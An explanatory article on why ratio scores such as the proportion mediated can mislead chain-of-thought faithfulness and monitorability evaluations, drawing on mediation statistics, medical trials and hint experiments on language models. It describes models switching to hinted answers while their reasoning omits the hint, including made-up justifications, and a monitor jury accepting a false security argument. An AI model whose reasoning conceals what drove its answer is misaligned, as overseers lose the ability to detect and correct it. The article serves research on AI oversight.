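# Why ratio scores of reasoning faithfulness and monitorability can mislead AI oversight

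## What the scores measure and how a share of an effect is computed

Most of today's large language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action. The CoT mainly serves to improve their answers, but developers also use it for oversight. They pass it to a monitor, usually another language model and sometimes a person. The monitor can then check the reasoning as well as the final answer for problems such as shortcuts, deception or bad steps in an analysis.

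Researchers have built many scores to measure how far a model's chain of thought (CoT) can be trusted. Many of these scores are fractions. Some divide the part of an effect that passes through the reasoning by the whole effect. Others divide the rate at which a monitor catches a behaviour by the rate it ought to reach. A developer who counts CoT monitoring among a model's safeguards may cite such a score when deciding whether to release the model. The division itself can make the score misleading, and to see why, one needs to know what the numerator and denominator measure.

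### Faithfulness and monitorability

The scores are meant to measure two different properties. Faithfulness is how accurately the chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader or another model can detect a behaviour of interest from what the model writes and does. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between the text and the computation inside the model, and monitorability as a relation between the model's text and output and a monitor's verdict, so only monitorability can change when the monitor does.

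Papers differ on what faithfulness and monitorability mean. Li and colleagues call a reasoning step faithful only if the model's internal activations encode its content and that encoding helps to cause the output. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses a behavioural standard, under which faithfulness is high when the steps the model relies on are the steps its reasoning presents as support. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model under study, whatever the monitor's abilities. Yet the score in that paper, g-mean², is the fraction of true cases that a monitor flags multiplied by the fraction of harmless cases it does not flag. Both fractions depend on which monitor is used, so the score fits better with Li and colleagues' view that monitorability depends on the monitor.

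In practice, reasoning can have one of these two properties without the other. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, analyse code for security holes. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with the step "identifies a vulnerability". Erasing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while erasing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence, at the edge of statistical significance, that the written step had something to do with the answer. They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury's grade for the analysis matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have matched 53%. In one case the jury accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. The claim is false because all the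 functions involved stop at the same null character, and a human expert with the same materials rejected it. The jury failed here because it could not judge the argument, so more faithful reasoning would not have helped.

Li and colleagues' other experiment had the opposite result. They told the same model that an expert endorsed a wrong option, and a monitor then correctly sorted all 22 cases by whether the answer had changed. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model that carried the expert's influence all failed, so nobody knows whether the reasoning described that influence correctly. The monitor didn't need the reasoning, because a rule that used only the final answer did just as well. The samples are small. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors, which would raise monitorability without changing how faithful the text is.

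### A question with a hint

These experiments need an influence on the model that the researcher controls. This is usually a hint, which is text added to a prompt to push the model towards a particular answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, then picks one of the other options at random and asks again with a hint for that option. The hint may be a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, or a piece of metadata that contains the answer. It may also be a visual pattern, with black squares beside the correct option in the worked examples and beside the hinted option in the real question.

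Many studies then look only at the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Models do poorly on this test. In Zaman and Srivastava's replication on three small models, the chain of thought did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the switched cases. They object that the omission may mean only that the text is incomplete, since any written account of a network's computation has to leave most of it out. To test this, they drew many samples for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 switched samples mentioned the hint came close to 90% for one of the models, gemma-3-4b-it. With the metadata and black-squares hints, extra samples made hardly any difference. Incompleteness therefore explains some of the omissions, but probably not all of them.

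Counting mentions also doesn't show how the hint affected the answer. The hint may have changed the reasoning, which then led the model to choose option C. Or the model may have reasoned much as before and picked C at the end because the hint suggested it. To tell these apart, a researcher has to measure both the hint's effect through the reasoning and its direct effect on the answer.

The model sometimes gives the hinted answer even without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) calls an outcome "intervention-caused" only if it appears under the intervention and would have been absent otherwise. The paper notes that the positive cases under an intervention include both caused outcomes and outcomes that would have happened regardless. A single rollout (one sampled run of the model, including its reasoning and answer) cannot show which kind it is, so researchers run the model many times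 and compare rates.

### Four conditions, three effects

In statistics, a mediator is something that stands between a cause and its outcome and passes on some of the influence. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied the idea to language models, with the prompt as the cause, the chain of thought as the mediator and the answer as the outcome. For a hinted question, the researcher collects reasoning that the model wrote without the hint and reasoning that it wrote with the hint, then pairs each kind of reasoning with each kind of prompt and has the model give only its final answer. Two of the four pairings are ordinary runs. The other two are transplants, in which the model answers after reasoning that it wrote for the other prompt.

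The figures below are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Condition | Hint in the prompt? | Reasoning written with the hint? | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | 0.20 |
| Hint in prompt only | yes | no | 0.30 |
| Hinted reasoning only | no | yes | 0.30 |
| Both | yes | yes | 0.80 |

Write P(a, b) for the probability of the hinted answer, where a is 1 if the prompt contains the hint and b is 1 if the model wrote the reasoning with the hint in view. The three effects are differences from the "neither" condition, whose value of 0.20 is the base rate:

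- Total effect (TE) = P(1, 1) − P(0, 0) = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60
- Natural direct effect (NDE) = P(1, 0) − P(0, 0) = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10
- Natural indirect effect (NIE) = P(0, 1) − P(0, 0) = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

These definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001), which states them for any cause and any mediator. The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything after it can respond. The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without that change. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed. One of Pearl's examples is sex discrimination in hiring, where the direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if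 employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them, while the men's qualifications stayed the same. The indirect effect is how much it would change if men had women's qualifications and employers still treated them as men.

"Natural" means that the mediator takes the value it would have had in each individual case, rather than one fixed value for everybody. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea, which is older than the term, to a 1992 paper by the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, who spoke of a "pure" direct effect.

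These quantities are hard to determine in medicine. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease. To compute the drug's indirect effect, a researcher must know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. As Pearl notes, the only way to find out is to treat the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Medical researchers therefore rely on assumptions that they cannot fully test. This is easier with a language model, because an evaluator can repeatedly give the same model the same question with and without the hint, and can copy its reasoning from one prompt to the other. But the copying makes the test somewhat artificial. Reasoning that defers to a professor looks odd under a prompt that mentions no professor, and the model may react to the oddity.

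### The share that goes through the reasoning

In the invented table the hint raises the probability of the hinted answer by 0.60. How much of that goes through the reasoning?

The obvious way to compute the reasoning's share of the effect is to divide the indirect effect by the total effect. This quotient, the proportion mediated, is 0.10 / 0.60 here, or 17%. An equally natural way is to calculate the direct fraction of the effect and attribute the rest to the reasoning, which gives 1 − NDE/TE = 1 − 0.10/0.60, or 83%. Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers.

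The gap comes from interaction, which is present when the effect of one factor depends on the state of another. Hinted reasoning adds 0.10 to the probability if the prompt contains no hint (0.20 to 0.30). If the prompt does contain the hint, the same reasoning adds 0.50 (0.30 to 0.80). The extra 0.40 belongs to the combination:

Interaction = P(1, 1) − P(1, 0) − P(0, 1) + P(0, 0) = 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.40

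The total effect is then 0.10 direct, 0.10 indirect and 0.40 interaction. The proportion mediated excludes the 0.40 from the reasoning's share, while one minus the direct fraction includes all of it. Medical statisticians use a finer, four-way decomposition of the total effect, described in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, and call this 0.40 the "mediated interaction".

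Without interaction, both methods of computing the share give the same answer. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) shows this for a linear model, where the cause directly adds a fixed amount β to the outcome and shifts the mediator by α, and each unit of the mediator adds γ to the outcome. The direct effect is β, the indirect effect is αγ, and the total is β + αγ, so both methods give a share of αγ / (β + αγ). Social scientists worked with linear models for decades, which may be why the idea of a single share seems natural. But language models are not guaranteed to be free of interaction. When a prompt states a hint and the reasoning repeats it, the two probably reinforce each other.

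In *The Mediation Formula*, Pearl (2011) interprets both versions. NIE/TE measures how far mediation is sufficient for the effect, meaning the share the mediator would produce alone if the direct path were disabled. The other version, 1 − NDE/TE, measures how far mediation is necessary, meaning the share that would vanish if the mediator stopped responding to the cause. Pearl illustrates the difference with invented data on a drug that also stimulates an enzyme. In the data, 80% of patients recover with both drug and enzyme, 40% with the drug but no enzyme, 30% with the enzyme but no drug, and 20% with neither. The drug raises the proportion of patients who have the enzyme from 40% to 75%. The total effect on recovery is 0.46, the direct effect is 0.32 and the indirect effect is 0.035. So about 30% of the drug's benefit depends on its stimulating the enzyme, but stimulating the enzyme without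 the drug would deliver less than 8% of the benefit. A company hoping to replace the drug with another enzyme stimulant should use the 8% figure, which is low enough to abandon the plan, while a doctor asking how much benefit would be lost if a second medicine blocked the enzyme response needs the 30% figure.

The same reading works for the hinted question. Suppose a developer has the model write its reasoning from a prompt without the hint, then shows it the full prompt only when it answers (the "hint in prompt only" condition). The probability of the hinted answer drops from 0.80 to 0.30, which removes 83% of the hint's effect. If someone instead puts reasoning written with the hint into a prompt without it, the reasoning alone produces 17% of the effect.

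The table is symmetrical, so the 83% doesn't show that the reasoning matters more than the prompt. Deleting the hint from the prompt before the model answers, while keeping the hinted reasoning, also lowers the probability to 0.30. The direct route is therefore necessary for 83% of the effect too. The two necessary shares add up to 167% and the two sufficient shares to 33%, so neither pair divides the effect into parts that make up the whole.

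Interaction can make the two versions of the share give opposite answers. In an example from Pearl's 2001 paper, a patient takes aspirin only while under treatment, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect on this patient, because it does nothing without the aspirin. If the aspirin also does nothing alone, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the patient recovers when given both. The share that goes through the aspirin is then 0% when computed as the indirect effect divided by the total effect, and 100% when computed as the part of the total effect that remains after subtracting the direct effect.

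Published work presents both versions as the share through the mediator, sometimes labeling both "indirect effect divided by total effect", because definitions of the indirect effect differ. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) uses a common alternative to Pearl's definition, in which the cause stays on while the mediator changes. In the hint notation that is P(1, 1) − P(1, 0), or 0.50, and dividing by the total effect of 0.60 gives 83%. Conveniently, the direct and indirect effects then add up to the total. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when there is interaction, definitions achieve this by including the interaction in one or more of the effects. Pearl dislikes this approach because the direct effect then describes switching the cause on while the indirect effect describes switching it off, which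 makes the two hard to compare. The objection is fair, but the convention is widespread, so a reader who sees a "share through the reasoning" with no further explanation has to check which formula produced it.

Neither version measures whether a monitor would notice anything. A model influenced by a hint may write a made-up chemistry argument for option C without mentioning the professor. Most of the hint's effect on the answer can pass through that reasoning, even though the text gives the reader no sign of where the effect came from.

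### Why evaluators divide

An evaluator could report the effects themselves, as Paul and colleagues did. They changed the question instead of adding a hint, and measured in percentage points how much accuracy the model lost. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 15.3 and a direct effect of 9.1, and GPT-4 had 40.0 and 22.2. It is hard to tell at a glance from these pairs which of the two early OpenAI models relied more on its reasoning, so it is tempting to turn each pair into a ratio. Dividing each indirect effect by the sum of its pair gives 63% for ChatGPT and 64% for GPT-4. The models now look alike, although GPT-4's indirect effect is more than twice ChatGPT's. The sum is also the total effect only if there is no interaction.

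A fraction still has attractions. It has no units, so accuracy points on one test and answer probabilities on another seem comparable. It looks as if it must lie between 0 and 1, so people can read it as a grade. It also appears to make models comparable even when a hint moves one of them much more than another. The article on Robins's work calls it natural, once a treatment is known to have an effect, to ask what "fraction" belongs to a given pathway. Current monitorability scores are also ratios. The one in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides a monitor's detection rate by a quantity derived from the hint's total effect, then caps the result at 1, a step needed only if the quotient can exceed 1.

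Dividing by the total effect creates three problems besides the ambiguity over interaction. First, when the hint barely changes the answer, the total effect is close to zero, and small errors in measuring it cause large swings in the share. Second, when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, they offset each other in the total, and the share can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In Pearl's example, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies that would cause it. Third, the share depends on the scale used to measure the outcome, so the same rollouts can give one figure in probabilities and another in logits, the log-odds scale on which language models score possible answers.

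## The proportion mediated in medicine and psychology

Statisticians knew about the problem with near-zero totals long before researchers began scoring chains of thought. *manymome*, a paper describing a software package for mediation analysis, credits the proportion mediated to the sociologists Alwin and Hauser (1975). Psychologists and epidemiologists adopted the measure. Miočević, O’Rourke and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, searched the applied literature and found that most mediation studies reported no effect size for the indirect effect. The rest reported either the proportion mediated or a related ratio, the indirect effect divided by the direct effect.

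Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, made a more careful count, covering 174 observational studies in epidemiology published from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 65 (37%) reported the proportion mediated, six reported a standardised effect and 103 reported no effect size. The proportion mediated was most common among the 23 studies that used the newer causal methods, 19 of which reported it. Only 17 of the 174 studies tested for an interaction between cause and mediator. Eight found one, and two of those eight included it in their estimates. Most of the studies therefore assumed there was no interaction of the kind that made the share in the hint example either 17% or 83%.

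### Why the ratio becomes erratic

The indirect and total effects are both estimates, each with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the study. In an invented study, the indirect effect is 0.02 and the total effect is 0.04, so the proportion mediated is 50%. The total effect has a standard error of 0.03, and we assume for now that the indirect effect has no error.

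A repeat of the study could easily produce a total one standard error higher, at 0.07, which would make the share 29%, or one lower, at 0.01, which would make it 200%. At two standard errors lower, the total would be −0.02 and the share −100%. If both effects were ten times larger and the standard error stayed the same, a shift of one standard error would move the total from 0.40 to 0.43 or 0.37, and the share only from 50% to 47% or 54%. The stability of the share therefore depends mainly on how large the standard error is relative to the total.

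As the total approaches zero from above, the share grows without limit, and on the other side of zero it reappears as a huge negative number. How often do such values occur? The share exceeds some large number r in size whenever the estimated total lies within 0.02/r of zero. The chance of landing in a narrow band around zero is roughly proportional to the width of the band, so

P(|share| > r) ≈ 2 × 0.02 × f(0) / r,

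where f(0) is the probability density of the estimated total at zero. If the errors follow a normal curve, f(0) is about 5.5 in this example. The share is then beyond ±1,000% in about 2.2% of repetitions, beyond ±2,000% in 1.1% and beyond ±10,000% in 0.2%. Each doubling of the threshold only halves the probability, whereas under a normal curve the probability of extreme values collapses far faster. Statisticians call this a heavy tail.

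The share has no mean because its tail is so heavy. Its mean size would be the sum of these probabilities over all values of r, but they shrink only in proportion to 1/r, so the sum grows without limit. In practice, the running average of many repetitions doesn't settle, because an occasional enormous value shifts it a lot.

Averaging the ratios can therefore give a very different result from dividing the averages. Take three repetitions of the invented study with totals of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01. Their shares are 29%, 50% and 200%, which average 93%, while the average indirect effect divided by the average total is 50%. Add a fourth repetition with a total of −0.001, and therefore a share of −2,000%. The average share falls to −430%, while the ratio of the averages rises only to 67%.

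Pitkänen, Bijlsma and colleagues (2021) faced this choice in *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood*. They followed 384,121 Finnish children and simulated moving every family in the lowest fifth of incomes up to the second-lowest fifth. In the simulation, self-harm in young adulthood fell by 2% in the whole population and by 7% among the children whose family incomes rose, though both confidence intervals reached almost to zero. They wanted to know how much of the reduction went through adolescent problems such as psychiatric disorders, poor school grades and placement outside the home. When they computed this share separately in each of 250 bootstrap runs (repetitions of the analysis on data resampled from the original), the results were too unstable to use. They instead divided the average indirect effect by the average total effect, which gave 67%. The median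 of the individual shares, a sensible check because a few extreme values hardly affect it, was 65%.

A large sample alone does not prevent this problem. Their study included 384,121 children, but the total effect was still small compared with its error because few young people harm themselves and the simulated change in income was modest.

### Two ways to compute an interval

A confidence interval ought to warn the reader when a ratio is this uncertain, but the commonest formula can fail to do so. The delta method treats the ratio as if it were a straight line near the estimated values. Writing s for the estimated share, it gives

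Var(s) ≈ [Var(NIE) + s² Var(TE) − 2s Cov(NIE, TE)] / TE²,

and the 95% interval is s plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that variance. This interval is always finite and always symmetrical. The errors of a ratio are generally lopsided, as *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* points out for a ratio that geneticists use, and the straight-line approximation is worst where the total is near zero.

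Fieller's method avoids the division. If the true share is g, then NIE − g × TE should be zero apart from random error. That difference is well behaved even when the ratio is not, so one can test every candidate value of g and keep those that the data do not reject:

|NIE − g × TE| ≤ 1.96 × √[Var(NIE) + g² Var(TE) − 2g Cov(NIE, TE)]

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in g whose roots are the limits of the interval, as *BEXCIS* sets out for the same genetic ratio. The coefficient of g² is TE² − 1.96² Var(TE), which is positive only if the total effect lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the coefficient is positive, the interval is bounded. Otherwise it is unbounded and may include every number, or every number outside a gap.

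Suppose the indirect effect in the invented study now has a standard error of 0.01, and assume for simplicity that the two errors are independent. The delta method gives a share of 50% with an interval from −38% to 138%. Fieller's method accepts every share above 1% and every share below −87%. Fieller's answer is correct, though it looks absurd, because the total effect might be positive, negative or almost exactly zero, so the data put no upper limit on the share. With effects ten times larger and the same standard errors, the two methods nearly agree, with intervals of 41% to 59% for delta and 42% to 60% for Fieller.

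The Finnish study reports a surprisingly narrow interval for the proportion mediated. Pitkänen and colleagues estimate the proportion at 67%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 73%, and report that Fieller's method gave very similar results. But the interval for their total effect touches zero, which should normally make the Fieller interval extremely wide or unbounded. The narrow interval may reflect only how precisely 250 runs estimated the two averages, rather than the uncertainty in the proportion itself.

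Estimating the proportion mediated is much less difficult when the total effect is large relative to its standard error. In a worked example from *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion* (Cheng, Spiegelman and Li, 2021), the total effect was −1.444 with a standard error of 0.213, almost seven standard errors from zero. The proportion mediated was 44%, with a delta-method interval of 29% to 58% and a bootstrap interval of 33% to 60%. Either interval is usable, although the upper limit of each is still about twice the lower.

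### How much data the proportion needs

Miočević and colleagues studied the problem by simulation. Their basic model has the same linear form as Pearl's, so the true proportion mediated is ab / (ab + c′), where a and b are the two steps of the indirect path and c′ is the direct effect. They set each coefficient to 0 (no effect), 0.14 (small), 0.39 (medium) or 0.59 (large), and used samples of 10, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 participants. They simulated all 320 combinations 1,000 times each, first with a continuous cause and then with a yes-or-no cause. For comparison, they computed standardised indirect effects, which express the indirect effect in standard deviations of the outcome.

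The standardised effects became steadily less biased and less variable as the samples grew, but the proportion mediated did not. Its bias was acceptable (within 5% of the true value) in samples of at least 500 if the direct effect was medium or large. When the direct effect was small or absent, the proportion could be badly biased even in samples of 1,000.

They then tested confidence intervals at sample sizes from 50 to 1,000. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and they accepted anything between 92.5% and 97.5%. The percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled estimates, never fell below 92.5% for the standardised effects, but it did for the proportion in a few combinations with fewer than 1,000 participants. A bias-corrected version of the bootstrap fell short more often, particularly for the ratios. In a smaller simulation with 50 participants,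 Bayesian intervals fell short only for the proportion.

These failures are fairly mild. The percentile intervals usually contained the true value, but they could be very wide, and more data did not reliably narrow them. A percentage is therefore misleading mainly when it is quoted without its interval.

Miočević and colleagues advise against using the proportion mediated unless the sample exceeds 500, a threshold that comes from a 1995 simulation. In Rijnhart and colleagues' review, 21 of the studies that reported it had fewer than 500 participants and, by that standard, should not have done so.

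The threshold is only a rough guide, since a larger sample helps only by shrinking the standard error. If a and b are both 0.14 in the simulated model and there is no direct effect, the total effect is 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02. With 500 participants its standard error is about 0.045, so the total is less than half a standard error from zero. About 42,000 participants would be needed to put it four standard errors from zero. If a, b and the direct effect are all 0.39, the total is 0.54, and 50 participants are enough to put it about 3.6 standard errors from zero.

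A trial can pass the 500 test and still give an imprecise estimate of the proportion mediated. Miočević and colleagues reanalysed a steroid-prevention programme involving 1,315 high-school football players, some of whom attended 14 sessions while the rest received a pamphlet. The programme raised the players' confidence in their training, and part of the increase seemed to come from treating the team as a source of information. The proportion mediated was 29%, with a percentile bootstrap interval from 10% to 79%. Calculated from the published figures, the total effect was nearly five standard errors from zero, so it was not near zero by ordinary standards. The standardised indirect effect was 0.078 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.028 to 0.135. When they added the players' view of how dangerous steroids are as a second mediator, the proportion mediated rose to 41% and the upper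 limit of its interval to 105%.

### A liver enzyme with a total effect near zero

An instructive recent case is *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* (Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi, 2026), which uses data from 1,498 American adults. The cause is a mixture of lead, cadmium, mercury and two industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, and the analysis compares having all five at the 25th percentile with all five at the 75th. The proposed mediator is a score for how much a person's diet promotes inflammation. The outcomes are six measures of liver health on a logarithmic scale, including the enzymes ALT, AST, alkaline phosphatase and gamma-glutamyl transferase (GGT).

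For GGT, the published proportion mediated is 38.1%, by far the highest of the six. Someone who read only the percentages would conclude that diet mediates more than a third of the chemicals' effect on this enzyme. The table lists the underlying effects in order of each total effect's distance from zero. The distances and the simple quotients are calculated from the published estimates.

| Outcome | Total effect | Distance from zero, in standard errors | Indirect effect | Indirect ÷ total | Published proportion (95% interval) | Standard deviation of the proportion, in percentage points |
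|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver fibrosis | −0.1986 | 2.8 | −0.0027 | 1.4% | 1.7% (−2.6 to 9.0) | 5 |
| Liver fat | −0.0447 | 1.3 | −0.0010 | 2.2% | 4.4% (−25.7 to 39.6) | 70 |
| Alkaline phosphatase | −0.0442 | 0.7 | −0.0014 | 3.2% | −0.1% (−46.2 to 46.7) | 110 |
| ALT | −0.0572 | 0.6 | 0.0028 | −4.9% | 0.7% (−71.5 to 60.1) | 146 |
| AST | −0.0139 | 0.2 | 0.0023 | −16.5% | −3.7% (−81.7 to 87.1) | 396 |
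| GGT | −0.0019 | 0.02 | −0.0033 | 174% | 38.1% (−65.6 to 77.1) | 2,210 |

All six indirect effects are small, each changing the outcome by less than 0.4%, and all six have intervals that include zero. GGT differs from the rest because its total effect is almost zero. The closer the total effect is to zero, the larger the standard deviation of the proportion mediated, which ranges from 5 to 2,210 percentage points.

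The GGT row contains two incompatible answers, 38.1% and 174%. To get 38.1%, Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi used a Bayesian method, which produces many plausible pairs of indirect and total effects, called posterior draws. They divided the indirect effect by the total effect within each draw and averaged the results. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect instead gives 174%, which lies outside the published interval. The total effect varied by about 0.12 in either direction, so in most draws it was not close to zero, and dividing a very small indirect effect by it gave a small share. The few draws with a total near zero gave very large shares, which largely determined the average, so a fresh set of draws could produce quite a different average. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that Fieller's method would not rule out any value for GGT.

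Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi repeated the analysis with a small change, adding adjustments for waist size, cholesterol, blood pressure and similar variables. The proportion mediated fell from 38.1% to −4.4% for GGT and rose from 0.7% to 43.2% for ALT, although the indirect effect on ALT was 0.0028 both times.

Instead of the ratio, they recommend interpreting the indirect and total effects with their intervals, and they conclude that there is little evidence that diet mediates the chemicals' effect. They can't exclude a small indirect effect, because their methods failed to detect one in simulations based on the same data.

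### Surrogate endpoints in drug trials

In drug development, a share of this kind can affect whether patients get a treatment. Measuring the outcome that matters, such as death or a heart attack, can take years and thousands of patients. A surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, cholesterol or tumour size, is a quicker measurement used in its place. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* that the incentive to use surrogates is smaller, shorter and cheaper trials. If regulators accept the surrogate, they can approve a drug before anyone knows how it affects the real outcome.

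*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict criterion for a surrogate, an outcome measured in place of the true one. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) turned this into a check on data by testing whether the treatment's effect on the true outcome drops to zero after adjusting for the surrogate. The paper's example was cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug. If cholesterol is a good surrogate for heart disease, patients with the same cholesterol level should have the same risk whether or not they take the drug.

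The trouble with this check is that a small trial can easily fail to find a remaining effect that is really there. Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. With Δ for the treatment's total effect and Δ_S for the effect that remains after adjustment, the proportion of treatment effect explained is

1 − Δ_S / Δ.

This measure has the same form as 1 − NDE/TE in the hint example. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners*, published in 2026, still uses it and treats a high value as a sign of a strong surrogate, but notes that the measure is undefined when Δ is zero.

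*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes the main criticisms of the proportion mediated. The "proportion" exceeds 1 if adjusting for the surrogate reverses the direction of the treatment effect. It works best when treatment and surrogate do not interact. A good surrogate should respond strongly to treatment, but a strong response also makes the numerator more variable. The confidence interval is wide unless the treatment effect is more than four standard errors from zero.

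Few trials meet that last condition. Planners usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the expected effect, which puts that effect about three standard errors from zero. Suppose the true proportion is 50%, the adjusted and unadjusted effects have equal standard errors, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The delta method then gives an interval from about 11% to 89% at three standard errors, and from 21% to 79% at four. A trial large enough to show that a drug works may therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the surrogate explains why. Freedman later used simulation to compare the Fieller and delta intervals for this ratio in *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio*. Miočević and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the proportion needs large samples, large effects or both.

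Even a precise proportion would give regulators no principled reason to accept a surrogate at 80% and reject one at 70%, because it does not predict how many patients a new drug would help. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, proposed two replacements. One is the association between surrogate and outcome among individual patients, after adjusting for treatment. The other, the relative effect, is the treatment's effect on the true outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The relative effect is still a ratio, but its denominator is often easier to measure, and it estimates how much benefit to expect per unit of change in the surrogate. A single trial cannot show that the relative effect is the same for other drugs, so later statisticians combined data from several trials.

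The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning about using a surrogate, in this case irregular heartbeats, to judge whether a drug improves survival. Irregular heartbeats are a sign of danger in patients with heart disease, and doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide partly because the drugs reduced them on the electrocardiogram. CAST, a randomised trial, then found that patients on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on placebo, according to Healthy Skepticism, a group critical of drug promotion.

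Researchers could not have predicted this by computing a proportion from the electrocardiograms, because the calculation also requires the drug's effect on deaths. Once they know that effect, they no longer need the surrogate to judge the drug. A high proportion from trials of an older drug would not have settled the matter either, since it describes how that drug works. According to DeMets in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, a surrogate must predict the clinical outcome and also capture every effect that the treatment has on it. The marker used for encainide and flecainide was linked to the disease, which was easy to check, but the drugs failed because of effects that the marker did not register.

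### What researchers now advise

Rijnhart and colleagues advise reporting the proportion mediated only if the sample has at least 500 participants, the direct and indirect effects do not have opposite signs, and the effects are large enough to matter clinically. Otherwise, they consider it enough to report the indirect effect with its confidence interval. If the outcome has no natural unit, as with a questionnaire score, they suggest a standardised indirect effect. Miočević and colleagues prefer the standardised effect in general, though it depends on how much the outcome varies in the sample. For yes-or-no outcomes, authors also need to state whether they use odds ratios or differences in risk.

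The software *manymome* now enforces part of this by computing the proportion only when all the effects have the same sign. This rule would exclude the 38.1% for GGT, where the direct effect was slightly positive and the indirect effect negative, but it would still allow the figure for liver fat, even though its interval runs from −26% to 40%.

A check on the total effect would catch both. Readers can usually do this from a published table by dividing the total effect by a quarter of the width of its 95% interval, which is about one standard error. If the result is below two, Fieller's interval for the proportion mediated is unbounded and the percentage is not worth quoting. In the football trial the result was nearly five, but the interval for the proportion still included both a tenth and three quarters, so the percentage needs its interval even when the total effect passes this check.

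## Hints that act through the reasoning and around it

Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct and indirect effects of hints on five language models and reported them separately. In one model, the reasoning pushed the answer away from the hint while the prompt directly pushed it toward the hint. Such effects can cancel, leaving a total effect near zero. The proportion mediated divides the indirect effect by this total, so it can then be extremely large or undefined even if the evaluator has measured everything perfectly.

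### Three hints and five models

The questions came from three public datasets: OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, which test school science, and StrategyQA. Three small models (gemma-3-4b-it, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B) answered all three sets. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, answered only OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The three hints (the professor, the metadata and the black squares) varied greatly in how often they led models to switch to the hinted option on the 500 OpenbookQA questions.

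| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 292 | 488 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 | 36 | 39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 179 | 368 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 174 | 488 | 6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 84 | 156 | 65 |

The black squares changed the largest model's answer on only 6 of 500 questions. Computing a share over all 500 would mean dividing by a total effect close to zero, as with the liver enzyme GGT.

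Zaman and Srivastava separated the two paths by swapping reasoning between the prompts with and without the hint, then calculated both effects using Pearl's definitions. From the hinted prompts, they used reasoning that did not mention the hint, to test whether such reasoning can still carry the hint's influence.

A hint can change a model's reasoning to support the hinted answer without appearing in that reasoning. In one example, a model had to say whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, it wrote that the mercury would resist the coin, and answered no. When the hint was that a professor favoured yes, the model wrote that the flowing mercury would pull the coin along, and answered yes without mentioning the professor in its reasoning.

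Under the professor hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on all three datasets, and every 95% interval excluded zero. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size, but the direct effect was clearly larger for gemma-3-4b-it on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. So reasoning that didn't mention the hint sometimes carried more of the hint's influence than the prompt did directly.

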